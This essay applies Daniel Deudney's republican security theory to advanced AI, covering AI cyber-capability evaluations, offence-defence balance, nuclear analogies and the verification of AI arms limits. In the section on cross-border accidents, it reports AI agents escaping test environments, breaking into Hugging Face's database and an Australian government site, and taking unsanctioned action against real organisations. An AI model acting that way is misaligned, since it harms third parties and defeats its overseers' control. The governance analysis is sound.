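# Republican Security Theory and Advanced AI: Can Mutual Restraint Bound AI-Enabled Destructive Power?

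## What is republican security theory, and what does it ask about AI?

Republican security theory is a line of thought in international relations about how people can live safe from violence. Its central idea is that two opposite conditions get people killed and oppressed: having no authority able to restrain violence, and being subject to an authority that nobody can restrain. The remedy is for people, and the political communities they form, to limit one another's power to do harm. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gave the theory its name and its fullest statement in *Bounding Power* (2007).

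"Republican" here refers to republics, not the American party. In a 2013 interview, Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, Deudney defined republics as political associations based on popular sovereignty and mutual limits, above all limits on violent power. In much of his book, he rereads older authors, from the Greeks to the nuclear strategists. He argues that the two leading schools of international relations each keep only part of what those authors knew. Realists start from the absence of any government above states and conclude that each state must rely on its own strength. Liberals study trade, institutions and the other ties between states. Realists therefore discuss violence and liberals discuss interdependence, but hardly anyone discusses how exposed people are to each other's violence, which Deudney thinks is the most important variable.

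His publisher, Princeton University Press, summarizes the result by saying that security means avoiding the extremes of both anarchy and hierarchy, and that technological change has enlarged the space within which people must do so. Because the theory accounts for technological change, it is worth applying to AI even though it was built on Venice and Philadelphia.

### Anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy

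Anarchy here means that no authority can restrain violence among a set of actors, such as neighbours in a lawless town or great powers. Even peaceful actors do badly under anarchy, because they cannot know who will attack and have to arm against everyone.

Hierarchy is order kept by subordination to one power. A king who disarms his feuding barons ends the danger from their feuds, but he is then the only armed party in the country, and his subjects cannot stop him from doing what the barons did. Deudney thinks the danger from the king can be as bad as the danger from the barons. He says realists miss this because they treat government as hierarchical by definition, which leaves people to choose between going unprotected and submitting to a ruler.

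Deudney's third term is negarchy, which he coined to mean order kept by mutual restraints, without subordination to one power. A court's power to strike down a law is one element of negarchy, and so is a legislature's control of the army's budget. Deudney applies the word to relations among states as well as within them, so it covers arms control treaties as well as constitutions.

Deudney also insists that anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy are the corners of a triangle, where other theorists draw a line from anarchy to hierarchy. On that line, a constitution full of vetoes can only be a weak government, but the triangle makes it a separate kind of order that can bind everyone tightly, including the people who run the government. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, describes republicanism more loosely, as a combination of different degrees of anarchy and hierarchy at different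 levels of political life. That reading makes it hard to see how two rivals could restrain each other more and more without someone ending up in command. Deudney's triangle at least allows for this possibility, which most proposals for AI agreements between states depend on.

### When anarchy becomes intolerable

A theory that anarchy is deadly has to explain why, for most of history, states had no common government and yet most of their inhabitants were not killed by foreigners. Deudney's explanation is that the danger depends on violence interdependence, the degree to which actors can do each other serious violent harm, given geography and technology. He distinguishes four degrees: absent, weak, strong and intense. Anarchy may be nasty when violence interdependence is weak or strong, but people can live with it, whereas intense violence interdependence makes anarchy incompatible with security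 and calls for real government.

Reilly (2020), in *The Long View*, a critical review first published in 2007, explains Deudney's "first anarchy" as the state of nature among individuals, where everyone is vulnerable to everyone else to an intolerable degree. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that even a weak man can kill a strong one, by stealth or with the help of friends. People form states to escape this condition. The states then face one another with no authority above them, which is the "second anarchy". In earlier times this second anarchy was seldom acute, because armies moved slowly, seas and mountains stood in the way, and weapons had a short range.

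Deudney defines a first anarchy by intense violence interdependence, whether the parties are individuals or states. States can therefore fall into this intolerable kind of anarchy if technology leaves them as exposed to each other's violence as neighbours in a lawless village, even if their borders and governments stay the same.

Deudney argues that the area under common restraint has to grow with the area in which people can readily kill one another. For example, the people of two mountain valleys might have spears. Anyone can reach anyone else's door in the same valley by nightfall, so each valley needs a common authority. The pass between the valleys is closed for half the year and raids across it are rare, so they can do without an authority over both. Once there is a road and each side has artillery, people can readily kill one another across the two valleys, so by Deudney's argument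 common restraint has to cover both. He describes the history of security as a series of such enlargements, starting with the Greek city-state. In Reilly's summary, by the middle of the nineteenth century industry was making war among states dangerous enough to threaten their old tolerance for having no common authority. Nuclear weapons then extended the problem to the whole planet.

The theory considers the speed of violence as well as its destructive power. Deudney contrasts two "modes of protection", which are recurring packages of security practices and the political structures that go with them. The realist mode concentrates violent capability in the state and keeps it ready for use. He argues that this works where violence is scarce and slow, but becomes dangerous where violence is abundant and fast. There he recommends the opposite mode, which he calls federal-republican and which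 uses practices that demobilise weapons and slow them down. He observes that much of nuclear arms control has really dealt with rockets, which cut the time between a decision to attack and the destruction of a city.

He concludes from this that security in the nuclear age requires states to leave anarchy. He proposes a compound union whose members restrain one another, and rejects a world state because it would replace one intolerable condition with another. He admits that such a union would be unprecedented and that even the best inherited theory offers little guidance on it. Critics focus on this gap. Inoguchi, for example, complains that the book leaves the path to such a union unclear.

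Deudney describes his arguments as practical. They focus on working out which arrangements would keep people safe in given material conditions, rather than on explaining what has happened or will happen. Reilly reads the argument more as a forecast, implying that world government "lies at no distant date in the future". On Deudney's account, a proof that AI had made anarchy among states intolerable would show that states need to restrain one another, though they might still fail to do so.

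### Restraints that nature supplies and restraints that people build

If security depends on restraints, their source matters. Inoguchi distinguishes restraints that come from material conditions, such as a geographical barrier or the absence of advanced weapons, from those that political actors have to construct.

The old republics relied heavily on the material kind. In Reilly's account, which draws on the book, ancient republics survived if they were small and poor and sat in isolated valleys or on islands. Those that expanded needed strong executives, who became monarchs and then despots. Venice, the Netherlands and England escaped this pattern because they could defend themselves at sea, and a navy is poorly suited to oppressing people at home. Their geography, which nobody had designed, spared them a large standing army and so limited their governments in some of the ways a constitution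 would.

Built restraints include divided powers, vetoes, elected representation, arms control and unions of states. They take effort to build and tend to arrive late. Deudney's example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in the ocean and in space. Scientists did not appreciate how much radioactive fallout a ground burst would produce until the first hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s. They then found that living things concentrate some of the isotopes. Public-minded researchers publicised the finding, and mothers learned that their children's teeth were becoming radioactive. Deudney argues that this new knowledge and the public mobilisation that followed played a key part in bringing about the treaty. The process took roughly a decade, and a slower-moving technology allows that much time.

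Deudney's main historical example of a built restraint is the United States before its Civil War. In *The Philadelphian system*, a 1995 article, he argues that the American union of 1787 to 1861 was neither an ordinary state, because the federal government had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor an ordinary state system, because its members had too little autonomy. The members shared a constitution in which power balanced power, guarding against both war among them and despotism over them. Deudney grants that the arrangement owed something to its time and place. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image*, which dates the system from 1789, describes its tensions as exploding into the war that ended it. The case shows that negarchy among armed polities can exist and can last for some seventy years, but it is weak evidence that such an order can survive a quarrel that matters more to its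 members than the union does.

Reilly questions both the theory's claims about geography and its trust in procedures. He points out that the Andes are as broken up by mountains as Greece, yet one of history's most centralised empires had arisen there by the sixteenth century, and that the islands and valleys of East Asia produced nothing like republics. These are good reasons to be wary of inferring a political order from geography, but they do less damage to the narrower claim that distance and weak weapons limit how much harm states can do each other. His second objection is harder to dismiss. Deudney trusts procedures to hold a republic together, and Reilly answers that procedures assume honesty and even public spirit in the officials who run them: "The world is full of failed states with splendid constitutions." Inoguchi adds that Deudney reconstructs a Western tradition and plays down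 similar ideas in the histories of many non-Western countries. Both points will apply to any AI agreement, which would need honest inspectors and would have to make sense in Beijing as well as in Washington.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

*Bounding Power* is about the nuclear age and what led up to it. AI appears in Deudney's later book, *Dark Skies* (2020), which is mainly about the danger of human expansion into space. A review in Centauri Dreams (2020) says AI is one of several technologies that worry him, along with nanotechnology, and objects that people will develop these technologies whether or not they expand into space. The blurb at the bookseller Nextory lists "runaway artificial superintelligence" with extreme climate change among looming catastrophes. Both accounts mention AI only as one danger among several. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, a post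 written for the effective altruism community, remarks that few people there seem to have engaged with the book, although that community is among the most concerned with such catastrophes. Most of what can be said about negarchy and AI therefore comes from other writers who apply Deudney's concepts, or has to be inferred by comparing those concepts with research on AI governance.

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by running data through the model during training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions and multiplications). A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Training one takes many specialised chips, so people looking for something countable in AI usually start with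 compute. In Deudney's terms, the scarcity of chips resembles an ocean because it holds some actors back without any agreement. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Publishing the weights removes much of the barrier for that model, because whoever downloads them doesn't have to pay for training.

### The questions for a new technology

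Deudney has begun to break the nuclear problem into general parts. The announcement for one of his seminars (Princeton University, 2022) lists the ideas he planned to use but does not define them: violence, interdependence, accessibility and distinctiveness. On a natural reading, accessibility is how easily actors can get hold of a weapon, and distinctiveness is how easily observers can tell it from other things. Combining these ideas with the concepts of *Bounding Power* gives five questions to ask about any new technology. The questions are an inference from his work, so any errors in them are not his.

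The first question is how much harm the technology allows and how fast. The other questions depend on the answer, because it determines whether anarchy among the technology's holders is still tolerable. The question is hard to answer for AI. Deudney is concerned with security from violence to bodies, and a model sitting on a server injures nobody. AI changes what people can do with other means, such as computer networks, pathogens or drones, and how quickly they can do it. Estimating the difference AI makes to those means is harder than measuring the yield of a bomb. Deudney thinks that even for nuclear weapons nobody has good grounds for saying how likely their use is or what would follow, and confidence about AI ought to be lower still.

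Republican security theory also asks who can see whether the limits are being kept. A party that accepts limits because others accept them needs some way of knowing that they have. An agreement therefore needs inspection, unlike a natural barrier such as an ocean. The harder the dangerous thing is to distinguish from harmless ones, the more intrusive the inspection has to be. From outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that streams films.

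The danger from a decisive AI capability depends partly on how many actors hold it. If only one does, the danger is hierarchy. If a handful do, they can watch each other and bargain. If hundreds do, somebody will always be outside the bargain. Holders are also harder to count than they are for warheads, because companies build the leading models and a company is not a polity. The count also assumes that somebody controls the capability. A runaway superintelligence would be a power with no party behind it to sign an agreement or be deterred, and Deudney drew his three kinds of order from dealings among human beings.

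The half of the theory that deals with hierarchy concerns whom the holders depend on. A ruler who needs soldiers, taxpayers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing, and their power to refuse restrains the ruler even where no constitution mentions it. Reilly notes that modern republics no longer depend on a citizenry in arms, and that popular sovereignty now works through representatives. Nuclear weapons had already reduced the number of people whose consent a leader needs. If machines can do the work of the remaining enforcers, this old restraint, which nobody had to build, could disappear, and a state could become more dangerous to its own people while keeping every treaty with its neighbours.

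One question is whether states can control the spread of AI-enabled destructive power. Arms control agreements between governments bind only governments. Deudney includes the theorists of "omniviolence", who study what happens when weapons leak to groups that nobody can readily deter, among the serious schools of nuclear thought. Uranium is a rare and bulky material that states can guard, whereas the weights of a trained model are a file that can be copied.

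## Does advanced AI make anarchy among states intolerable?

Deudney's case for restraint among states depends on his claim that some anarchies are intolerable. He is confident that nuclear weapons created one. Whether AI could create another, or make the existing one worse, depends on which of two easily confused meanings of "intolerable" is used.

### Two readings of "intolerable"

On the material reading, anarchy between two states is intolerable when each can destroy the other at will and neither has a defence that would prevent it. This depends on weapons, distance and protection, not on intentions, so it can be true even of two governments on excellent terms. This reading is also closer to Deudney's definition of a first anarchy, which rests on intense violence interdependence.

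On the comparative reading, anarchy is intolerable when people can expect to lose more under it than under common restraints, counting the risk that the restraints turn into a tyranny. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophic war under anarchy and L the loss from that war. Common restraints lower the chance to q. They also cost c a year to run and bring a yearly chance t of a despotism whose harm is T. Anarchy is then intolerable if

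(p − q)L > tT + c

Deudney doesn't use this notation, but it includes both of the dangers he fears, with anarchy on the left and hierarchy on the right. If a tyranny would be as bad as the war and the running costs are trivial, restraint is worth having only when it reduces the risk of war by more than it increases the risk of tyranny. A weak treaty can therefore be worth having when a world government is not, even if the world government would prevent more wars.

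Either reading can hold without the other. Two nuclear powers can destroy each other at will, but if deterrence keeps p tiny and the only available union is a police state, they do better under anarchy. Two countries whose fishing boats keep colliding can't destroy each other, but an agreement on radio procedure would save boats every year at little expense. Deudney needs both readings. He uses the material one to argue that nuclear anarchy is incompatible with security, and he needs something like the comparative one to argue that a union of mutually restraining states would be better than a world state or the status quo.

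AI could raise violence interdependence through cyberattacks, faster design of weapons and defences, and accidents that cross borders. The harms differ considerably in size, speed and how well anyone can defend against them.

### Attacks on computer systems and infrastructure

Deudney (2024) describes nuclear forces as a machine for supplying violence, which part of humanity built alongside the far larger complex of machines and infrastructure that serves ordinary needs. Cyberattacks don't need a separate machine because they travel through civilian infrastructure. Every connected country is therefore within range of every other, even across oceans and mountains. The scarcity of skilled people has been the main limit on such attacks, and AI models can now do some of what those people do.

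The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on a set of self-contained hacking tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. That length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, counting from late 2024, was 4.7 months, which multiplies the length by nearly six in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends.

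The rate doesn't depend on one unusual model, because the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. The current level is harder to measure. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks are nearly too easy to measure its ability. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, so its results understate what the models can do.

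AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to work through from beginning to end. Working through one is closer to hacking a ministry than solving a puzzle is. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and another called Cooling Tower in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and AI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

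Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, sums any government can afford. The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra presumably describes a single quick run.

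AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than it intended. The simulated network was small and its software was not fully up to date. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

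A test by the security firm Irregular suggests that the models are still weak at evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent on evasion, up from 51. An attacker needs evasion most when somebody is watching, and nobody was watching Zero Energy. AISI's result is therefore good evidence that models can find a way through strong barriers, but little evidence of what happens when the owner notices.

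The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 give some idea of actual harm. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says* reports that a breach of Canada's export permit system affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. Officials found it on 25 November and restored the service on 28 November. ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) also describes an attack on the European Commission, which detected it on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November. Another attack forced Britain's welfare and pensions department to take some services offline. These intrusions were serious, but neither article reports a death, and the services came back within days or weeks, whereas a city hit by a nuclear weapon would not.

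So cyberattacks fall far short of the material reading on present evidence. The observed harm is probably a low estimate of the possible harm, because spies and criminals in peacetime have little reason to do the worst they can, and a state able to cut off a rival's electricity in winter would keep quiet about it until a war. That gap does not justify assuming a catastrophe, though, since a capability nobody has seen could be used to support any conclusion.

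The capability is also spreading. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that hackers linked to China and North Korea already use one freely available AI attack tool. The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs that might have to deter each other, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but an arrangement that depends on a handful of governments knowing each other well will not work among so many states.

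### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so better models don't necessarily make attacks more successful. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

A toy model shows how this could work for software. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability x, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, so the expected number of usable flaws is 20x(1 − x). That number is 1.8 when x is 0.1, 5 when x is 0.5, and 1.8 again when x is 0.9. If AI steadily raises x for both sides from a low level, security worsens until x reaches 0.5 and then improves.

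But the good period depends heavily on how quickly offices install updates that repair the flaws. If the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds before the attacker gets to them, the expression becomes 20x(1 − x/2), which keeps rising towards 10 as x approaches 1. On those assumptions, better AI for everyone keeps making everyone less safe.

Encouragingly, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that frontier AI has already helped two British pilot schemes find and repair over 1,000 security flaws in government computers. Haigh wants organisations to patch within hours. He also tells them to take offline the old systems they can't patch or monitor properly, which are common in large public bodies.

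Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, offer a more general reason for calm. They argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations must change how they work before they can use an invention well, and they do so slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This is persuasive about armies and power companies but less comforting about cyber defence, where a small team of intruders can adopt a new model in an afternoon while a ministry is still going through procurement. Slow adoption by defenders is what keeps the toy model in its bad period. The Canadian government similarly said of the November breach that many of the flaws and techniques were familiar, but that AI helps attackers find and use them more quickly, which leaves less time to respond.

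The offence-defence argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI cyberattacks will become unstoppable, but a weaker reason to expect that countries will be equally safe. Rich states with good models and competent administrators may be able to defend themselves against these attacks years before poor states can.

### Faster design of weapons and of defences

AI might also help states design weapons that do harm directly. Among nuclear powers, more destructive power seems unlikely to change the material reading, because they can already destroy each other. The more interesting possibility is that AI lets one of them escape this vulnerability and so gain something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

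The political scientist James Fearon argues against this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He uses "artificial general intelligence" loosely, for everything from present models to systems far beyond human ability. He says such a system would end mutual vulnerability only if it enabled either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

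A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them. For example, a plan with a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, works only 37 per cent of the time. Real plans have backups, so this figure isn't a forecast, but the attacker couldn't reliably calculate a better one. Fearon adds that the target will use decoys, randomise its movements and further isolate its command systems from outside networks. He thinks missile defence is harder still, because an opponent can overwhelm the defences, vary the missiles' paths or deliver weapons by other means.

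He also argues that turning AI-generated designs into military power would take time. Even if an AI system produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and train the units, and thousands of small decisions would have to go through organisations whose members want different things. He guesses that AI would favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes that more dangerous. He worries more about individuals and small groups with biological weapons than about states, which can deter each other.

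Fearon's case is strong on whether AI would let one nuclear power conquer another, but it doesn't apply to most states, because they have no nuclear weapons and can't threaten an invader's cities. Fearon accepts that early users of AI-improved weapons may take territory from such states, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. The vulnerability would usually be one-sided, so it wouldn't satisfy the material reading, which requires each side to be able to destroy the other. In Deudney's terms, the weaker state faces hierarchy.

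In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out a difficulty within the nuclear argument, which is that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to acquire a disarming strike may attack first. AI could then raise p in the comparative inequality without changing L. Fearon himself thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely but sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other might strike first.

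Some of Fearon's countermeasures would worry Deudney, too. Fearon notes that if AI threatened a country's communications with its missiles, the country could program them before launch and do without later contact, which he calls dangerous. Such measures preserve the ability to retaliate by removing chances to call off an attack. Deudney advises slowing weapons down when violence is abundant and fast. If the nuclear balance survived AI by becoming quicker and more automatic, states would be as vulnerable as before and have less time to correct a mistake.

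### Accidents that cross borders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with computer tools. During the testing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They gained access to the company's production database, ITPro reports. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* describes several incidents in 2026, including this one, in which AI agents escaped from testing environments and broke into other companies' networks.

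An accident like this can confuse both sides. The victim may be dealing with an attack before the developer knows it has launched one.

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so that breach was not an international incident. In June 2026, however, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, according to TechRadar. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. Australia is an American ally and could take an explanation on trust. If the agent had hacked a Chinese ministry's website during a tense week, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether this was a botched test or an American operation, and the American government might not have known either.

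Governments, as well as companies, can cause these accidents. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. It later examined Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, over the incident. So a British state body was running an American company's model, and it isn't obvious which of them a foreign victim should hold responsible. AISI has also found that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

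Accidents have so far caused little direct harm, much less than the deliberate attacks on governments. But an accident could cause harm within a day or two if agents work as fast outside a test as they did on Zero Energy, and it is hard for victims to defend themselves when they don't know that anything has gone wrong elsewhere. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough, and called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset.

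Accidents fall far short of making anarchy intolerable on the material reading, but they make a good case on the comparative one. Governments could agree to make their developers contain dangerous tests and to tell other governments promptly when containment fails. The cost c is modest, and such an agreement seems very unlikely to lead to despotism, so t is close to zero. The agreement would therefore be worth having even if it prevented little harm, and if it kept even one accident from turning into a war between nuclear powers, the benefit would far exceed c. The same argument can't justify states handing control of AI to a common authority, because t would no longer be close to zero.

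### Nuclear weapons and the union that never came

Deudney's critics can reply that, on the material reading, nuclear weapons made anarchy intolerable decades ago. As Fearon points out, they can destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army, and no reliable defence exists. If a danger that plain didn't lead states to form a union, a much vaguer danger from AI is unlikely to.

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes how Albert Einstein and other prominent figures campaigned for an immediate world state from Hiroshima until about 1950. The American government's Baruch Plan would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. It failed, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites research that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Deudney's own remedy, which states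 also haven't adopted, is more modest than a world state. In an interview for the World Government Research Network, he and Cabrera discussed moving control of nuclear weapons to the global level, perhaps with a global agency holding part of the launch codes.

Deudney can answer that he was prescribing mutual restraint, not predicting it, so states' failure to adopt it doesn't refute his claim that anarchy among them is intolerable. But states have gone without it since the 1940s and survived, which ought to raise some doubt about how dangerous anarchy was.

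A better answer is that states did adopt some mutual restraints. They banned most nuclear tests and agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and each agreement is a small piece of negarchy. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. Deudney would expect roughly this pattern, in which exposure to violence leads to restraint.

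This answer leaves the theory with a dilemma. If partial restraints have kept nuclear anarchy tolerable, then states didn't need the union. If the restraints were too weak to matter, they can't count as a success for the theory. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, argues from Cold War history that Deudney's mutual restraints would not solve the problem even if states adopted them. The restraints have also proved reversible. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, and Fearon thinks this helped prompt Russia's work on new ways of delivering nuclear weapons that no missile defence can stop.

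The absence of nuclear war may partly reflect luck. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since have passed without a nuclear war. If we assume for simplicity that the chance of war is constant and independent each year, the chance of getting through 77 years is 93 per cent at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, 46 per cent at 1 per cent, and about 10 per cent at 3 per cent. The record is therefore some evidence against a risk as high as 3 per cent, but it does little to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent. Over the next century, those two rates imply a 10 per cent and a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war. Someone can therefore accept that no nuclear war has happened and still reasonably believe that anarchy is intolerable on the comparative reading.

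The appeal to luck is the strongest part of the republican reply, though deterrence is a serious rival explanation. Perhaps p is low because each side is afraid, and fear restrains states in the way Deudney wants institutions to. Fearon leans towards this view, although he too says that nobody can eliminate the risk of nuclear war. The historical record can't settle which explanation is right, but it does count against any claim that material vulnerability alone will push states into a union. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, suggests that vulnerability is not enough partly because nuclear powers are attached to their established identities as states, which holds them back from common security even when their survival would favour it.

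Deterrence also does not carry over well to AI, because it works against deliberate attacks by a known enemy. Canada's government did not identify who was behind the November intrusions, and a developer whose agents have escaped from a test may not know that the agents have attacked anyone. Threatening retaliation does not prevent accidents, and it may turn one into a war. If fear kept the nuclear peace, then states most need some other restraint for accidents and anonymous attacks.

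The last republican reply is that institutions lag behind technology and a union may still come. Without a deadline nobody can test this, so it can't do much to defend the theory. But the lag is a real problem for AI. The test ban came about a decade after scientists understood the danger of fallout, and the danger from hydrogen bombs changed little in that time. Within about three months, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability from eight months to 4.7, and the next two models it tested were already ahead of the new estimate. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. In the meantime, governments could start on arrangements for containing tests and reporting accidents, which require much less agreement.

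## Can states see each other's AI capabilities as well as they see nuclear arsenals?

An agreement to limit what AI systems can do requires more of governments than an agreement to report accidents, because each side gives up capabilities that the other might secretly keep. A government that can't tell whether the others are observing their limits has little reason to observe its own.

A little algebra shows how well each side needs to see. Suppose that cheating brings a state a gain G if its rival fails to notice in time, and a loss C if the rival does notice. Let d be the probability that the rival notices. Cheating then pays when

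(1 − d)G > dC

which is the same as d < G/(G + C). If the gain and the loss are equal, a rival that notices more than half the time makes cheating a bad bet. If the gain is nine times the loss, the rival has to notice more than 90 per cent of the time. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage puts G very high, and so needs d to be close to 1. Each government can also do this sum on the other's behalf. When d is low, even a government that means to comply has to assume that its rival is cheating.

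Governments can raise d without a rival's cooperation by using satellites, intercepted messages, spies and public records. A technology's observability is how much they can learn this way. They can also agree to inspect each other, and how much inspection they need depends on the technology's observability.

In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The missile agreements of the 1970s also relied on satellites and other national intelligence, without inspectors on the ground. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the AI race involves similar uncertainty about rivals. She thinks the main danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before anyone has artificial general intelligence, when governments are unsure what their rivals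 can do or intend.

### Distinguishability and integration

Two other contributors to that volume, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain why states find some technologies much easier to limit than others by comparing them on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A state has to inspect more closely to catch cheating when distinguishability is low, and close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high. For example, an inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learns how the country makes its other drones.

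Missile silos do well on both dimensions, partly because of choices that governments made for other reasons. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters, from the same sites. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted inspectors at both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviets refused. By the 1970s, both countries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos at remote ranges to protect them from attack, while their space rockets stayed above ground, so satellites could tell the two apart. Long-range rockets also had few uses, so watching them revealed little about the rest of either country's forces.

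Biotechnology does badly on both. The organisms are microscopic, a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons, and medicine and farming also use the technology. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Western governments understood the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

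Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. Software that plans deliveries can also plan the movements of a drone swarm, and no one can tell which it is doing by looking at the outside of the computer. They also expect AI to make the military and civilian versions of other technologies harder to tell apart. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it can look more like a cargo ship. They think states could convert civilian AI systems to military use in hours, whereas earlier conversions took months.

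Civilian and military uses of nuclear fuel are as hard to tell apart as those of AI. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States still accepted inspectors in these plants, and Vaynman and Volpe think this was because nuclear technology is a narrow field. An inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe's verdict on AI is persuasive for AI as a whole, but probably too pessimistic about the training of frontier models. Companies often train these models at a few very large sites, which makes training look more like nuclear fuel than like software in general. The comparison is imperfect because the same sites also serve paying customers. Vaynman and Volpe also tested their theory only on weapons and weapon platforms, leaving out components and enabling technologies such as microprocessors. They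 describe AI as an enabling technology, so their judgement about it is extrapolated from other cases.

How easily states can distinguish civilian from military uses of a technology affects arms races as well as treaties. In *Dual-use Distinguishability* (2019), an article about 3D printing in nuclear programmes, Volpe argued that a new technology fuels competition when it makes civilian investment look like a weapons programme. A technology can also reduce competition by making civilian aims easier to show, as the spread of light-water reactors did for countries that only wanted electricity. AI developers have no equally convincing way to show a foreign government that a data centre is only for civilian work.

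### How nuclear arsenals and AI compare

The differences are easier to judge item by item.

| Feature | Nuclear arsenals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Silos, submarines, bomber bases and fuel plants; the key material is radioactive | Very large data centres; the chips are not radioactive, and a trained model is a file |
| Countability | Satellites can count silos and bombers, but not stored warheads | Observers can count buildings and cooling units and estimate chips, but can't count models or copies |
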